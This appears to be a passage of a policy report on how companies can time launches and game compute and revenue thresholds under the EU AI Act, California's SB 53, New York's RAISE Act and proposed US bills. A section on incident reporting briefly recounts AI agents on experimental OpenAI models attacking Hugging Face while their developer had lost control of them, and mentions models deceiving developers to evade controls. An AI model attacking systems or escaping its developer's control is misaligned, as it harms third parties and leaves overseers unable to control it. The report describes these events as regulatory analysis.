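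### How the delay enlarged the exempt group

The postponement gave companies more time both to comply and to qualify for the exemption. Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* shows the clause's old and new wording. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system, including those in Annex I products, for which the duties were due to start a year later.

| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
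|---|---|---|
| Duties were to start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties now start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Original cut-off for the exemption | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| New cut-off for the exemption | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The cut-off therefore moved by 16 months for Annex III and by 24 months for Annex I, although the Annex I duties moved by only 12. Under the original text, a high-risk medical device launched in early 2027 would have missed the exemption and had to comply from August 2027. It can now stay on sale without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly.

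The delay enlarges the exempt group even if no company changes its plans. If 100 new Annex III systems reached the market each month, the delay would exempt another 1,600. The EU's data protection authorities warned of this effect in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion on the digital omnibus*. They acknowledged the practical pressures but asked legislators to limit any delay to what was strictly necessary.

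There were practical reasons for a delay, since both the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. Without the standards, a provider has to prove separately that it meets each requirement. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports signals from the drafting committee that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the duties were due to start. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs significantly without good reason. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, had argued for a delay.

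Delay alone may not solve the problem. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that providers may still be waiting for standards when the new dates arrive, and that there are still few bodies qualified to assess systems. However, AlpacaX's *EU AI Act high-risk deadline moved to 2027*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the first supporting standard, on quality management, is now available.

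Critics of the delay were more worried about the exemption. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless the provider substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that providers of the riskiest systems have the most to gain from launching early because those systems face the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, feared that companies would race to market before late 2027.

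The critics have the better argument about the exemption, even if the delay was justified. Late standards are a good reason to let a provider comply later, but not to excuse it permanently, because a provider that had no standard to follow in early 2027 can follow one in 2029. The original treatment of Annex I products also shows that the legislators could have moved the duties without moving the cut-off. Recital 177 bases the exemption on legal certainty and continuity of use. Those are reasons to protect an employer that already relies on a system, but much weaker reasons to let the provider sign up a thousand new employers in 2028.

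### A start date that waits for standards

Under the European Commission's rejected proposal, the high-risk duties would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, and to Annex I systems after twelve months. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively if the Commission had not confirmed this in time. Parliament and Council fixed the start at those dates, which removed any chance of an earlier one.

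A conditional date would have made the exemption harder to plan for, but a company that could move quickly would still have qualified. Suppose the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready. The duties for Annex III would have started on 1 September, and a hiring tool launched that November would have missed the exemption. But its maker would have had six months' warning and might have launched in August instead, at extra cost.

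It would also have made planning harder for companies that wanted to comply. Companies send experts to the committees that draft the standards, so some would have had a reason to work slowly if finishing the standards brought the duties forward. The fixed latest dates would have limited what they could gain by delaying.

### Four months to mark AI-generated content

The same regulation included a much tighter legacy clause for generative AI systems. The duty to mark their output, for instance with watermarks or metadata, applied from 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

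The original Act had no special rule for such systems, and Hogan Lovells noted that some lawyers might therefore consider existing ones permanently exempt. The Commission proposed a six-month grace period (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025, *European Union's AI omnibus proposal offers 10 key changes for companies*). Cuatrecasas reports that the Council also wanted six months, Parliament wanted three, and negotiators settled on four.

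An image generator launched on 1 August 2026 got four months longer to add the marks than one launched a day later. If adding them was a one-time cost of a million euros, a four-month delay saved about 16,000 euros at a 5% discount rate. Few companies would rush out an unfinished product for that. The fixed end date also meant nobody had to decide whether an upgrade was significant.

### Has anyone timed a launch?

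Neither Soares nor the law firms name a company that has timed a launch to the high-risk cut-off. The lawyers' advice shows companies can easily learn about the exemption. SRD recommends recording a system's design before the cut-off, including its training methods, decision thresholds and sample inputs, and reviewing every later update. Companies that already have a system can lawfully follow this advice without changing a launch date.

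Launches before August 2026 would be hard to interpret, because companies did not know whether the old cut-off would stand. IAPP's *A view from Brussels time is of the high risk essence* predicted that the timetable would remain uncertain until late spring. The new dates took legal effect only on 27 July, six days before the old cut-off. In December 2026 the Annex III cut-off is a year away, so most companies have little reason to hurry yet.

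A rush in autumn 2027 may also be difficult to detect. Providers don't have to enter exempt systems in the Act's public database, so authorities will have no complete list of them or of their first sales. Researchers would have to collect launch dates from elsewhere. The two cut-offs could help them separate early launches from ordinary changes in the market. If launches of Annex III systems peaked in November 2027 and launches of Annex I products in July 2028, the deadlines would be a more likely explanation than the state of the economy.

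## When do the EU's duties for general-purpose models begin?

The AI Act sets a separate timetable for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which alone can enforce these duties, could not demand information or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

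A provider could therefore gain time by releasing a model before August 2025 to get the later compliance deadline, or by releasing one afterwards and putting off compliance during the year without fines. The evidence of late compliance is much better than the evidence of early releases, at least for the duty to publish a summary of training data.

Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, and adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law. The Act's strictest class covers models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The usual threshold for this class is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

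### Does an upgraded model keep the 2027 date?

Developers often release improved versions of a general-purpose model, but Article 111(3) has no rule for upgrades like the one that ends a high-risk system's exemption when its design changes significantly. An upgrade released in 2026 therefore keeps the 2027 deadline only if it is legally the same model as the one on the market before August 2025.

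The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, define "model" broadly. Under paragraph 23, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training in which it acquires general abilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as development of the same model. Orrick's law firm summary, *EU Commission* (2025), describes such later development as "never a new model". The Commission defines it this way because developers compress, merge and retrain models in ways that make it hard to tell where one ends and the next begins.

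Suppose a company starts pre-training a model called Heron in January 2025, uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it in the EU in July. The company then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the same base to reason and write code. In March 2026 it releases the result as Heron 2, which is better at almost everything.

| Release in the EU | Training | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, July 2025 | First pre-training run | 2 August 2027 |
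| Heron 2, March 2026 | Same base, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP more | 2 August 2027, on the Commission's reading |
| Heron 3, June 2026 | New pre-training run | Its release in June 2026 |
| Another company's upgrade of Heron, March 2026 | Same base, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP more | Its release in March 2026 |

Section 5.3 of the European Commission's guidelines, on the transition, leaves little doubt about how the Commission would treat Heron 2. It says the 2027 date covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and refers back to the section with the same-model rule. However, pre-training a model before August 2025 isn't enough to qualify for the later date. If Heron had first reached the market in September 2025, it would have had to comply at once. The Commission invited providers in that position to explain how and when they would comply, but didn't give them the extra two years.

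### The case against the Commission's reading

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recital 97 of the Act states that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". That wording doesn't distinguish between the original provider and anyone else, but the Commission applies it mainly to modifications by others.

According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, earlier Commission working documents contained a stricter rule, which would also have treated a provider's own changes as a new model if they used more than a third of the original training compute. Under that rule, Heron 2 would have had to comply on release in March 2026, because its extra training used 75% of the original compute. The law firm considers it arguable that the final guidelines let upgrades keep the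 2027 date, but says they do not clearly resolve the question.

The reasons for giving older models extra time also don't apply well to Heron 2. A provider may not be able to reconstruct exactly which data it collected years ago, so the European Commission doesn't require providers of older models to retrain them where past actions cannot be undone, and it allows justified gaps in the summary of training data. But a company that buys or collects new data in 2026 can easily record what that data is.

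The law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), written before the guidelines appeared, that every modified version should share the original model's date. The firm called it "farcical" that a minor tweak might bring duties the original model did not yet have. It also pointed out that a provider can't usefully document a change to a model's architecture if nobody has documented the architecture itself. These are good reasons to spare minor tweaks, but weaker reasons to spare Heron 2. The firm thought any line between small and large changes might be arbitrary, but the Commission drew one for outsiders.

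In practice, Heron 2 very probably keeps the 2027 date, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. However, a judge in a private lawsuit would not have to follow the Commission's reading, and Simmons & Simmons warned that such lawsuits over non-compliant models were possible from August 2025.

The rule gives providers a reason to keep building on an old base. Its wording may also be exploitable, because the guidelines leave unclear whether a second huge training run that starts from Heron's existing weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would be a new pre-training run or more work on the old model. Outsiders often can't tell which base a release uses. But the benefit ends in August 2027, and few companies would hold back a better base just to postpone paperwork. There is no evidence that anyone has used this possible loophole.

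### One third for outsiders

If another company obtains Heron's weights and makes the same improvements, it can't rely on paragraph 23. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an outsider becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the original training compute, which for Heron is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an outsider using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a provider. Clifford Chance concludes that the duties should then apply to the modified model even though the original has until 2027 to comply, but it expects questions about how this works in practice.

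The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed number because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number would cover minor changes to large models but not major changes to small ones. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would reach a third, but expected more to do so as companies spent more on them.

An outsider that doesn't know how much compute went into the original model, and can't estimate it, must use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. For Heron, this would lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the true one. An outsider can therefore come under the rules sooner if the original provider keeps its compute figure secret.

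The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the additional safety duties.

A contractor that upgrades Heron on the original provider's behalf does not count as an outsider, so the upgrade keeps the 2027 date. It may be hard to tell who made a change, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. It is unclear whether two modifications that each use 20% of the original compute would together pass the test.

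### Two weeks to report a large model

One duty for providers of the largest models can begin before a model is finished. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts.

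Suppose a company decides on 1 March 2027 to use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10²⁴ for generating private training data and 2 × 10²⁴ for later training. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the notice is due by 15 March even if the company starts training in April and plans to release the model in the autumn. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep checking. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could turn out to have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

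The same-model rule works against the provider here. Heron 2 counts as the same model as Heron, so its training compute is added to Heron's. A company therefore can't stay below 10²⁵ by splitting training across versions and counting each one separately.

A provider may submit evidence that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the evidence. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties still apply from the day the model met the legal test.

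The two-week rule also covered models that, as of 2 August 2025, companies were training or planning for later release. The Commission expected companies to notify it by 16 August of any such models with systemic risk, but it could not fine them for missing that date until a year later.

### GPT-5 missed the cut-off by five days

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Had it put the model on the EU market a week earlier, it would have had until August 2027 to comply under Article 111(3). Moving a nearly finished launch forward by a week usually costs far less than buying a truck or laying a keel early. A company determined to get the later date would probably have launched earlier, so the timing is evidence against simple front-loading.

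It does not prove that OpenAI ignored the timetable. The later date was worth less to a company prepared to be late anyway. Suppose compliance costs 1 million euros a year and the discount rate is 5%. A provider that would otherwise have complied on time saves about 1.9 million euros in present value by qualifying for the 2027 date. A provider that would have ignored the duties until August 2026 saves only the second year's cost, about 0.9 million euros.

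OpenAI might also have argued that GPT-5 was a continuation of an older model, which would have made an early release unnecessary. One launch also can't show what other companies did.

### The year without fines

The enforcement gap created a different incentive, which was to comply late. A provider that released a model in September 2025 without publishing a data summary was in breach, because the European Commission had made clear that the duties applied even before it could enforce them. But the Commission had also announced that, from August 2026, it would fine providers who were "not fully compliant on that date". A provider that waited until July 2026 to publish its summary therefore seemed to run little risk of a Commission fine.

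A large developer can prepare a summary of its training data at little cost, but publishing it reveals something to competitors and copyright holders about where the data came from. Suppose a company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion values another year of secrecy at €20 million. Before August 2026, it faced no fine for waiting. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since then the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company the maximum is €300 million, so even a 7% chance of paying it would outweigh the value of the secrecy.

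### Who published a summary of training data?

A summary is due by the time a model reaches the EU market, according to a European Commission FAQ. It must follow a set template and include details such as the 10% of internet domains from which a large provider scraped the most content. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, so a delay of a few weeks was understandable.

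The delay at the largest developers lasted much longer. Open Future, an advocacy group that had wanted a more demanding template, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were not meeting even the weaker one. In early 2026, Digital Watch reported in *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* that the Commission was questioning whether leading companies' vague disclosures complied.

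That March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published only a paragraph or two about their data in other documents. The researchers graded five summaries from other developers and passed four, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative. Since small teams wrote adequate summaries, cost is a poor explanation for the large companies' failure to do so.

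Blankvoort and colleagues presume that the companies were exploiting the year before enforcement. The companies had an incentive to do so, but the researchers had no direct evidence of motive. Some providers may have thought that the 2027 date still applied to their new models because they were built on older ones, although that could hardly excuse every new release.

Many more summaries appeared around the enforcement date. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin published its count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. By the beginning of December, the lab's regularly updated list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, showed about twice as many summaries.

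| Date | Summaries found | Models thought to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Five graded, none from OpenAI, Google or xAI | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August count of missing summaries leaves out models whose summaries are not due until 2027. Both counts are preliminary, and some summaries counted as missing may exist, because the lab had trouble finding even published ones. It found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, on separate web pages. The numbers of missing and found summaries both grew as developers kept releasing models and the lab kept looking.

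The timing suggests that enforcement mattered. Many AI developers waited until the Commission could fine them, whereas websites had rushed to comply before the GDPR took effect and then partly relapsed. Chinese companies were even later. In August the lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, but by December its list also included ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

Providers that published a summary did not necessarily comply fully. In August the summaries averaged a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Google had used single documents for broad families of models, even where the models and their training differed significantly.

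### GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol

OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL did not know why, but reasoned that if Sol was built on Luna, OpenAI might not need a separate summary unless the two differed enough to count as separate models. AIAL planned to treat such cases as separate in future, because both models were large, highly capable and, in its view, posed systemic risk.

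That is a weak reason under paragraph 23, which depends on the pre-training run and on who did the later training. Two versions can both pose systemic risk and still be the same model. But counting as the same model doesn't remove the need for a summary. According to the European Commission's FAQ, versions may share a summary only if its content would be identical for each, and the summary must state which versions it covers. A version trained on different data needs its own summary, though this can cover only the additional data and refer to the original for the rest.

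So if Luna and Sol used the same data, OpenAI could have complied by naming Sol in Luna's summary. If Sol used additional data, OpenAI had to add at least a short supplement. In December AIAL still listed Sol's summary as missing, along with the summary for a third version, GPT-5.6 Terra.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was also on the list. If it shares a pre-training run with a Claude model that was on the EU market before August 2025, its summary isn't due until August 2027 on the Commission's reading. An outside researcher would need to know the model's training history to tell whether Anthropic is late.

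### What the Commission and the companies answered

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. His firm represents model providers before the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative, but says the requests show that it now expects providers to have used that time to prepare.

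The Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security and risk.

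Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine for failing to answer, separate from any fine for the missing summary.

Firms may not be able to avoid a fine by waiting for the time limit to expire either. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but under draft rules from October 2026, six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

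## Which dates and thresholds in US AI laws can be gamed?

California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect three months after the governor signed it, and it has no exemption for companies that were already building such models. Companies therefore gained very little by rushing out a model before the start date. The law's thresholds are easier to game, because a company's duties depend on how it trains, sells and upgrades its models.

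Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines two classes of company. A *frontier developer* trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest class. A *large frontier developer* is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

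Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage. A company that released a model in December 2025 avoided the report for that model, but had to publish one for the next substantially modified version. If the company was large, its framework still had to cover the December model.

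### Can a developer split the training?

A developer can't stay under the compute threshold by dividing one model's training into stages. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose that in May a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it over the summer. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the company owes a report when it releases the improved version, a few months later than if it had done all the training before the May release.

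Splitting the training between companies might be more effective. SB 53 adds together the revenue of a company and its affiliates, which it defines as companies under common control (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that one "person" has used or intends to use, without mentioning affiliates. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company adds another 6 × 10²⁵, the model passes the threshold, but under a literal reading neither company does. A court might well reject that reading, because the act requires judges to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. There is no sign that any developer has tried this.

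California's wording also leaves open whether the computing power used to make training data counts. A developer could have a very large model write millions of worked answers and then train a smaller model on them. The European Commission does count the computing power used to generate private training data.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 doesn't require the company to notify anyone at that point, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company that stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations had planned to stop there.

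### A company that passes $500 million in March

The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it lags behind a growing company. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and has $300 million in revenue that year. In 2027 it brings in $170 million a month, so its revenue for the year passes $500 million in March.

| Date | What happens | Duties under SB 53 |
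|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Training starts | Reporting critical incidents, protecting whistleblowers, making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| First release | The model reaches customers | A basic report covering matters such as intended uses and languages |
| March 2027 | Revenue for the year passes $500 million | Nothing new |
| 1 January 2028 | The company becomes a large frontier developer | A published framework and an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns |
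| By the end of March 2028 | Three months have passed | A summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, unless the company has set another reasonable schedule |
| First release in 2028 | A new or substantially modified model reaches customers | A fuller report that summarises the risk assessments and their results |

The company has nine months to prepare after it passes the threshold. A company that passes it on 30 December has two days, because SB 53 gives newly large developers no extra time. The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large frontier developers. If the first company failed to publish its basic report in 2027, the state would need another law to fine it.

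This company could hardly avoid becoming large, because it is on course to earn about $2 billion in 2027 and would have to forgo $1.5 billion of that to stay under the threshold. A slower-growing company that expects $510 million could avoid it easily by starting $12 million of December contracts in January. If this delays the customers' payments by a month, the company loses about $50,000 in interest at 5% and escapes the stricter class for all of 2028. Moving revenue across New Year might work, but window dressing on a single day wouldn't, because the test adds up the whole year's revenue. Sending the invoices late may not be enough, since the act doesn't define revenue and companies usually record it when they deliver a service.

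A more important weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A laboratory could spend $1 billion of investors' money on training a model and use it only for its own research. With no sales, it would not count as a large frontier developer, so it would not have to publish a framework or send the state its assessments of the risks from internal use. The laboratory might simply have no product ready to sell, but it could also delay selling one to stay below the threshold.

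### What counts as a release or an upgrade?

The report on a model is due by the time the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. Developers need that exception so that outside experts can test a model before release. But a company could let 300 business customers try a new model for six months and call this an evaluation. If the customers pay for the model and use it in their daily work, it would be hard to argue that evaluation is the primary purpose. The company would have a better argument for postponing the report if they use the model for free and fill in a monthly questionnaire.

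An upgrade needs a report only if the new version is "substantially modified". The act tells each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when that is the case. Suppose a company's framework treats a gain of 10% on a set of capability tests as substantial and compares each version with the one before. Three upgrades of 8% each would improve the model by 26% without a new report:

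$$1.08^3 \approx 1.26$$

If the framework compared each version with the last one the company had reported on, the second upgrade would exceed the threshold, because two 8% gains compound to 16.6%. SB 53 doesn't prescribe either method. A developer has to follow its framework and, if it materially changes the framework, publish a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see a sudden loosening. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, so they don't have to tell outsiders how they judge an upgrade.

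The first public dispute about an alleged breach of SB 53 concerned the wording of a company's own rules. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's own safety framework required. The group said the model had reached the framework's "high risk" level for cybersecurity, which triggered the requirement. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the report published with the model. The dispute shows how much can depend on language that the developer writes and interprets, though the complaint did not suggest that OpenAI had shifted a date.

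### Models that nobody has released

Most of the reporting follows a release, so a developer can postpone it by keeping a model in-house. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring developers to send confidential summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. A developer that chose to report every January might not tell the office until January 2028 about risks it had assessed in February 2027, in a model it had since replaced. The office could object that a yearly schedule isn't reasonable for models that change so quickly, but the act sets no maximum interval.

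A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so the deadline doesn't depend on a release. The developer can't easily delay discovery on purpose, but poor monitoring also delays it.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. As Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the attack fell outside SB 53. The law's definition of a critical incident suggests why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally has to reach the catastrophic level. A model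 deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Pho reports that Wiener considers the narrower approach a mistake. In August, OpenAI said the state should amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom then ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, CalMatters reported in September (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The attorney general's suit, filed in November, relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which have no compute or revenue threshold, so a developer can't avoid them by staying small or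 delaying a release.

### Who can change the thresholds?

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may become a poor guide to which models are most advanced. The Department of Technology must therefore review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The need for outside verification would favour a measure that doesn't depend on a developer's private intentions.

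The department can only recommend changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, but that the final version leaves this to the legislature. Companies will therefore see any change coming. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold in January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028. That would give companies a year to finish a release or rearrange their training. A faster procedure would give them less warning, but would also make it harder for an honest company to know what rules its next model will face.

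One of the main choices California still faces in implementing the policy is which companies it should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others. The choice will matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

### New York copies California's revenue test

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but said that its obligations were not specific enough and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments in March 2026.

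New York's original RAISE Act bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but uses California's revenue test to identify large developers. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

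The change lets the well-funded laboratory with no sales escape New York's stricter class as well as California's. Its $1 billion of spending on computing would have put it well above the original cost threshold. A cost test would also cover a developer sooner than a revenue test, because a company pays for computing while it trains the model and earns revenue later. But a cloud company that owns part of a developer could get around a cost test by renting the developer $130 million worth of computing for $95 million, and a regulator would then have to decide what the fair price was.

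Using the same revenue test in both states saves companies from tracking two definitions. It also lets the company with $510 million of expected revenue leave the stricter class in both states by delaying the same $12 million of contracts. Moving to another state would be less useful, because New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

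A developer has little reason to rush out a model in December 2026 to beat the New York date, because California already requires a report on the same release. But New York amended its law months after signing it, and companies may have learned that delaying compliance can make sense when they expect legislators to soften a law before it takes effect. A company that rushed to comply with the original bill would have prepared for a cost threshold that never took effect. The amended law has a simpler rule and penalties a tenth as large.

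### A law that looks back to 2022

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) leaves almost no room for front-loading, because it covers systems released up to four years before its requirements began. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post documentation about the data they used to train their systems. According to SB 53's official digest, this duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022, and substantial modifications to them, if the developer makes them available to Californians.

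Suppose three companies offer similar image generators in California, released in March 2023, December 2025 and January 2026. All three owe the documentation, so the second company would not have avoided it by rushing to launch before New Year. Under the EU's rule for general-purpose models, by contrast, an early release could postpone the same kind of duty by up to two years.

The California legislature passed AB 2013 in 2024, more than two years after the look-back date, so no company could respond to the bill by moving a release to before that date. This also avoids the problem Nash raised, of people acting even before the announcement. However, a developer may have to describe data it collected before it had any reason to keep records. That burden is manageable when the developer has to write a document, but requiring it to retrain a model from 2022 would be much harsher.

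A developer could still avoid documenting an old system by withdrawing it from California before 2026, but it would lose the sales, and publishing something vague would be cheaper. A look-back date determines which systems need documentation without ensuring that the documentation is informative, as the poor marks for the EU's training-data summaries showed.

### Three bills in Congress

No federal law yet sets comparable duties for frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the thresholds in California and New York would still matter if one passed.

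The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give a regulator much more power than a reporting rule does, but the requirement would still apply only at release. A developer that expected a refusal could keep the model in-house and use it to build the next one. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of a broader June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, which used the same test of $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax. If Congress returned to that test, the laboratory with no revenue could escape the stricter duties nationwide.

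The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before internal or external deployment. A developer could no longer postpone the tests by delaying a model's release, though it might still argue about when an experiment becomes a deployment.

The proposal's weakness is its start date. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they call a very long wait given the pace of AI. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, most of the duties would begin on 1 January 2029. SB 53, by comparison, gave companies three months. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex in half a year, so a developer could release several models during an 18-month window. Whether it would gain by releasing them before the duties began would depend on how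 the final law treated models already in use. A better reason than most for delay is that a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards.

The draft reduces the danger because the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. Even before the other rules applied, the Secretary could stop a developer that rushed out a plainly dangerous model. The power would be less useful against a model whose risks only careful testing would reveal, because the evaluators might not have started work yet.

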